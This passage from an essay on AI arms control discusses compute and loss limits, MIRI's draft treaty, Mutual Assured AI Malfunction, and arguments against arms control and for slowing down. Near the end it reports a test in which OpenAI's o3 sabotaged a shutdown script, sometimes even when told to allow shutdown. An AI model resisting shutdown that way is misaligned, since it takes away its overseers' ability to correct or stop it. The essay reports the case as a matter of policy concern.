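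The same thing would happen to the chips that inspectors ignore. After three years, a group of 16 H100s could do in 27 days what once took it two years. To keep the original level of protection, inspectors would have to start tracking single chips, and the ban's threshold would have to fall from 10²⁴ FLOP to about 4 × 10²².

A yearly factor of three is probably too low now. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, looks at how fast the cost of an ability falls once some developer has reached it, which is the kind of progress that matters for a limit. One commenter calculated a yearly factor of 16 to 26 from part of the data. The commenter thought this was reasonable or slightly high for the cost of reaching a benchmark score, but that the analysis overestimated progress in algorithms themselves.

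| Yearly factor | What a fixed limit admits after three years | Time for 16 H100s to match what had taken two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 27 times as much | 27 days |
| 16 | about 4,100 times | about 4 hours |
| 60 | 216,000 times | about 5 minutes |

The bottom row is hard to believe, partly because it assumes that an exceptional rate lasts for three years. But even at a rate of 16, the limit would have to fall a hundredfold in about 20 months. The ban would then begin at 10²² FLOP, a level at which the draft originally required no reports.

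A low limit may lose its effect more slowly than these figures suggest. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In Davidson's example, which uses invented numbers, one method multiplies the efficiency of a small run by 1.1 and that of a run 100,000 times larger by 4. Developers confined to small runs would gain less from such methods and find it harder to discover which ones work in large runs.

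Progress can also speed up suddenly. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast.

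That is a change in loss, which bigger training runs also lower, so it can't simply replace the factor of three. If better methods kept the same share of the improvement, and each equal drop in loss needed the same multiple of compute, the yearly factor would rise from 3 to 3^7.1, or about 2,400. More likely, one of those assumptions is wrong or the burst was temporary. In *gw's Shortform*, a forum reply to METR, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of delayed research at once. If so, some of the jump will not repeat.

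The burst matters for a treaty even if it was temporary. If officials had set a limit in 2025 on the assumption of steady progress, the limit would have been wrong within months. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could lower the limit immediately, but only for 30 days. After that, the United States and China would both have to agree to the lower limit, and whichever country was benefiting more from the new methods could refuse.

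That is why the draft also bans research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues know that this ban is the draft's most controversial part, but they think that without it, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough for governments to interview and monitor.

Scher and colleagues wanted the halt to begin before AI could do much of the research itself, because governments would otherwise have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. If Amodei is right, AI has already begun to do much of that research. Inspectors learn less from interviewing human researchers if software agents do much of the work. But the agents need chips, so inspectors could still detect them under a treaty signed now if they monitored what the chips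 are running and not just whether someone is training a large model.

### Limiting loss instead of compute

One way to deal with better methods is to limit the result. When Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures, he proposed that each developer set limits based on loss and other measurements. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that a developer would promise not to cross each limit until it had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. He responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's loss figures too.

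A limit on loss, unlike a limit on compute, does not weaken when a new method achieves the same loss with a tenth of the compute. For this reason, a METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* considers loss a better basis for a limit than compute, though perhaps not exactly the right one.

Loss does not measure what a model learns after pretraining, when developers use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for good answers, to teach it to reason and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their scores on a general measure of capability as 127 and 149. Lorica adds that a loss limit would encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

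A loss limit would therefore become less effective over time too. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared openly released reasoning models that started from equally good pretraining. Their capability scores still rose about half as fast as those of the best open models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If that also holds for the leading companies, two years under a fixed loss limit would produce roughly one year of normal progress. It might produce more, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

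A treaty could limit both compute and loss, but checking both would be harder than checking compute alone. Inspectors can count chips without seeing a model. To measure loss, they would need access to the model and a test text that the developer had not used in training.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who warned against an AI Manhattan Project in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think the threat of sabotage could restrain such projects without an agreement. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. The rivals might begin by spying and then secretly corrupt a training run, attack the power supply or, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. No state that expects this should find the attempt worthwhile.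 Hendrycks and his co-authors believe the major powers are already in roughly this position.

MAIM is only partly comparable to nuclear deterrence. A country that threatens nuclear retaliation would be responding to an obvious attack, while under MAIM it has to act first, against a project that may look like ordinary business and might never have succeeded. The threat works only if rivals detect the project in time, the state behind it believes they will act, and the resulting conflict stays limited.

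It is much harder to see what happens inside a data centre than to see the building. The acceleration at OpenAI began around February 2026, but the public had no measurement of it until November, when the company chose to publish one. Foreign spies may have known earlier, but a government relying on satellites would have seen the same buildings before and after the change. As AI improves through better software, satellite photographs will become less useful for judging who is ahead.

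Rivals would also need to agree on what counts as a bid. Some people would regard the speed-up that Amodei describes as the start of the process MAIM is meant to prevent. Beijing's public response has been to agree to a dialogue and an incident channel. Chinese leaders may not believe Amodei, or may not think the process has gone far enough to act against. Either way, American companies have little reason to think that China regards their work as a bid.

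The threat's credibility is just as doubtful. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China or the United States would attack the other over AI now, but they recall that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. A government might do so again if it thought a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. They also doubt that cyberattacks would be enough. Suppose a rival has a 70 percent chance of noticing a bid for such an advantage in time, and a 60 percent chance of stopping it once noticed. The rival has to do both, so the bid would still survive 58 percent of the time. A developer could also keep copies of its model in several places and resume training after an attack.

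Some critics of MAIM want to repair it. David Abecassis, who helped write MIRI's draft treaty, has proposed changes he thinks it needs to meet the conditions for deterrence. Others, such as Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, are more dismissive.

An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that fear would not stop states from racing to build AGI, even if the chance of catastrophe was high. It describes a "suicide region" in which two rival governments know that the technology could destroy them but fear the other's victory more. All countries share the risk of extinction, but only the winner gets the prize, so each has a reason to launch an unfinished AGI before the other does.

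This is true only if each side expects the other to race. An example uses the same payoffs as the stag hunt (1 for winning, −1 for losing, −9 for disaster) but raises the chance of disaster to 50 percent. If China is certain to build, the United States expects −5 from pausing and −4.5 from racing with even odds of winning, so it races. If China would pause, the United States expects 0 from pausing too and −4 from building alone, so it pauses. Two frightened governments can get stuck in the race the article describes, but they could also leave it if each could see that the other had stopped.

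MAIM would make victory in the race less likely. But the Lowy article's objection remains serious, because a government that expects sabotage may rush to finish, hide its project or skip tests that would give rivals more time to act.

Keeping the conflict limited might be the hardest condition to meet. If a secret attack looks like a software fault, the victim has less reason to retaliate, but other states learn nothing about the consequences of a bid. An open attack makes those consequences clear but puts the victim's leaders under pressure to respond. The same data centres may serve hospitals, banks and the armed forces, so an attack meant to stop one training run could look like the start of a war. A break-in by a rogue agent, the kind of accident the incident channel is meant for, might also be mistaken for sabotage.

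MAIM would be more convincing alongside a treaty. A register of chips would make secret projects easier to spot, and with a numerical limit, every government would know what was prohibited. Governments could then threaten sabotage in response to a breach of a rule the other side had accepted, rather than a guess about its intentions.

### The case against any AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that a treaty would be worse than no treaty because China would sign it in order to break it. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They say American courts and agencies would enforce the treaty on American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its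 own companies escaped it. China also lags in AI models and chips, so it would gain from anything that slowed everyone down.

They also think AI is poorly suited to arms control, because the same model can write a legal brief or help with a cyberattack, and an inspector would see no difference in the equipment. They point out that Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles between the wars without serious consequences, and they describe the Soviet record on arms treaties as extremely poor. They warn that international cooperation could spread AI technology, as the Atoms for Peace programme spread nuclear technology.

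They instead want the United States to deny its adversaries chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing, software and skilled people, while developing AI "as quickly as possible" itself. They cite estimates that the West's hold on these inputs will last five to ten years, and think good policy could make it last ten.

Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude wrote most of the article's section on the current state of AI, including its argument about verification, and that they edited it. This doesn't affect whether the argument is right.

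The Soviet biological weapons programme supports their point about cheating, and a treaty with no inspections would deserve their criticism. But MIRI's draft assumes each side will try to cheat, so it gives inspectors to both countries and lets both countries keep spying. It also limits training runs by size, so inspectors do not need to know whether someone will use the model for law or hacking.

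Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also requires tracking chips. They say that hardware is the most visible of the inputs they want to control, and complain that restricted chips have reached China through misleading paperwork in Singapore and through rented cloud computing. This is good evidence that tracking is weak today. But if the United States could improve tracking enough to keep chips away from China for ten years without Chinese help, it could presumably count them better with inspectors in China. If it can't improve tracking that much, their policy would also be hard to enforce.

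They are right that the United States would lose its lead under a treaty like MIRI's. Both countries would face the same limit on training, so America's larger stock of chips would matter much less. Scher and colleagues admit this and consider it worthwhile because they expect the alternative to end in disaster. Someone who thinks the danger is small should reject the treaty, but those who take it seriously might read the five-to-ten-year estimate differently, as a reason to negotiate while the United States still has something to offer.

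Dodge and Hochberg say less about losing control. They describe a test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when told to allow the shutdown. They take this behaviour seriously enough to say that AI systems may need to be treated as actors in their own right. Yet denying chips to China would not stop an American model from behaving this way, and hurrying would leave less time to correct it.

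### Slowing down alone

A country could also slow down without waiting for a deal. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is not in a state's own interest. They say that racing harms safety research and that winning may bring less than expected, because spies could soon copy the winner's advance and even a clear lead might not let a country dominate its rivals.

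If they are right, a government should refuse to race even if its rival keeps racing. But refusing would not make the government safe, since the rival could still build an AI that nobody controls. The more easily others can copy a lead, the less it is worth, and the sooner they will reach the same danger.

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Slowing to half speed instead wouldn't delay the most advanced AI any longer. China would catch up after a year, in which the United States would have made six months' progress, so the most advanced AI would still be six months behind where it would have been. The leading country can delay the most advanced AI by no more than its lead, unless its rivals slow down too. They might, if they depend on copying American models or had been racing mainly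 out of fear.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, so six months would be useful but too short. He also thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Researchers can now study those problems in existing systems, so each extra month would help more than it would have then.

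A single company has less room to slow down than a country, because its domestic competitors may be only weeks or months behind. White reported in September, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, that other major developers had backed Amodei's call, but they sacrifice nothing until one of them delays a model. A company acting alone can still make its promises easier to check. Amodei wants outside evaluators to have much the same access as employees, so that they can watch how a company trains its models, report incidents and confirm that it keeps its commitments. Banks already accept a similar arrangement with resident government supervisors.

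Pachocki's loss limits could also begin with one company. It would publish its loss, name the next limit and let resident evaluators confirm that it had stopped there, which would give competitors a specific commitment to match. If none did, the company could drop the promise after a few months and give up at most part of its lead.

Governments can prepare for a halt without waiting for a rival to agree to one. They could require evaluators at every frontier developer, as Amodei asks, and help protect model weights. Rendall and colleagues suggest joint research on AI safety with China, which might succeed even if talks on limits failed. That research would improve the odds that whoever built superintelligence first knew how to control it. A government could also start funding the development of tamper-resistant chips now. If the chips take two to five years to develop, starting only after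 a treaty is signed would mean relying on resident inspectors for at least that long.
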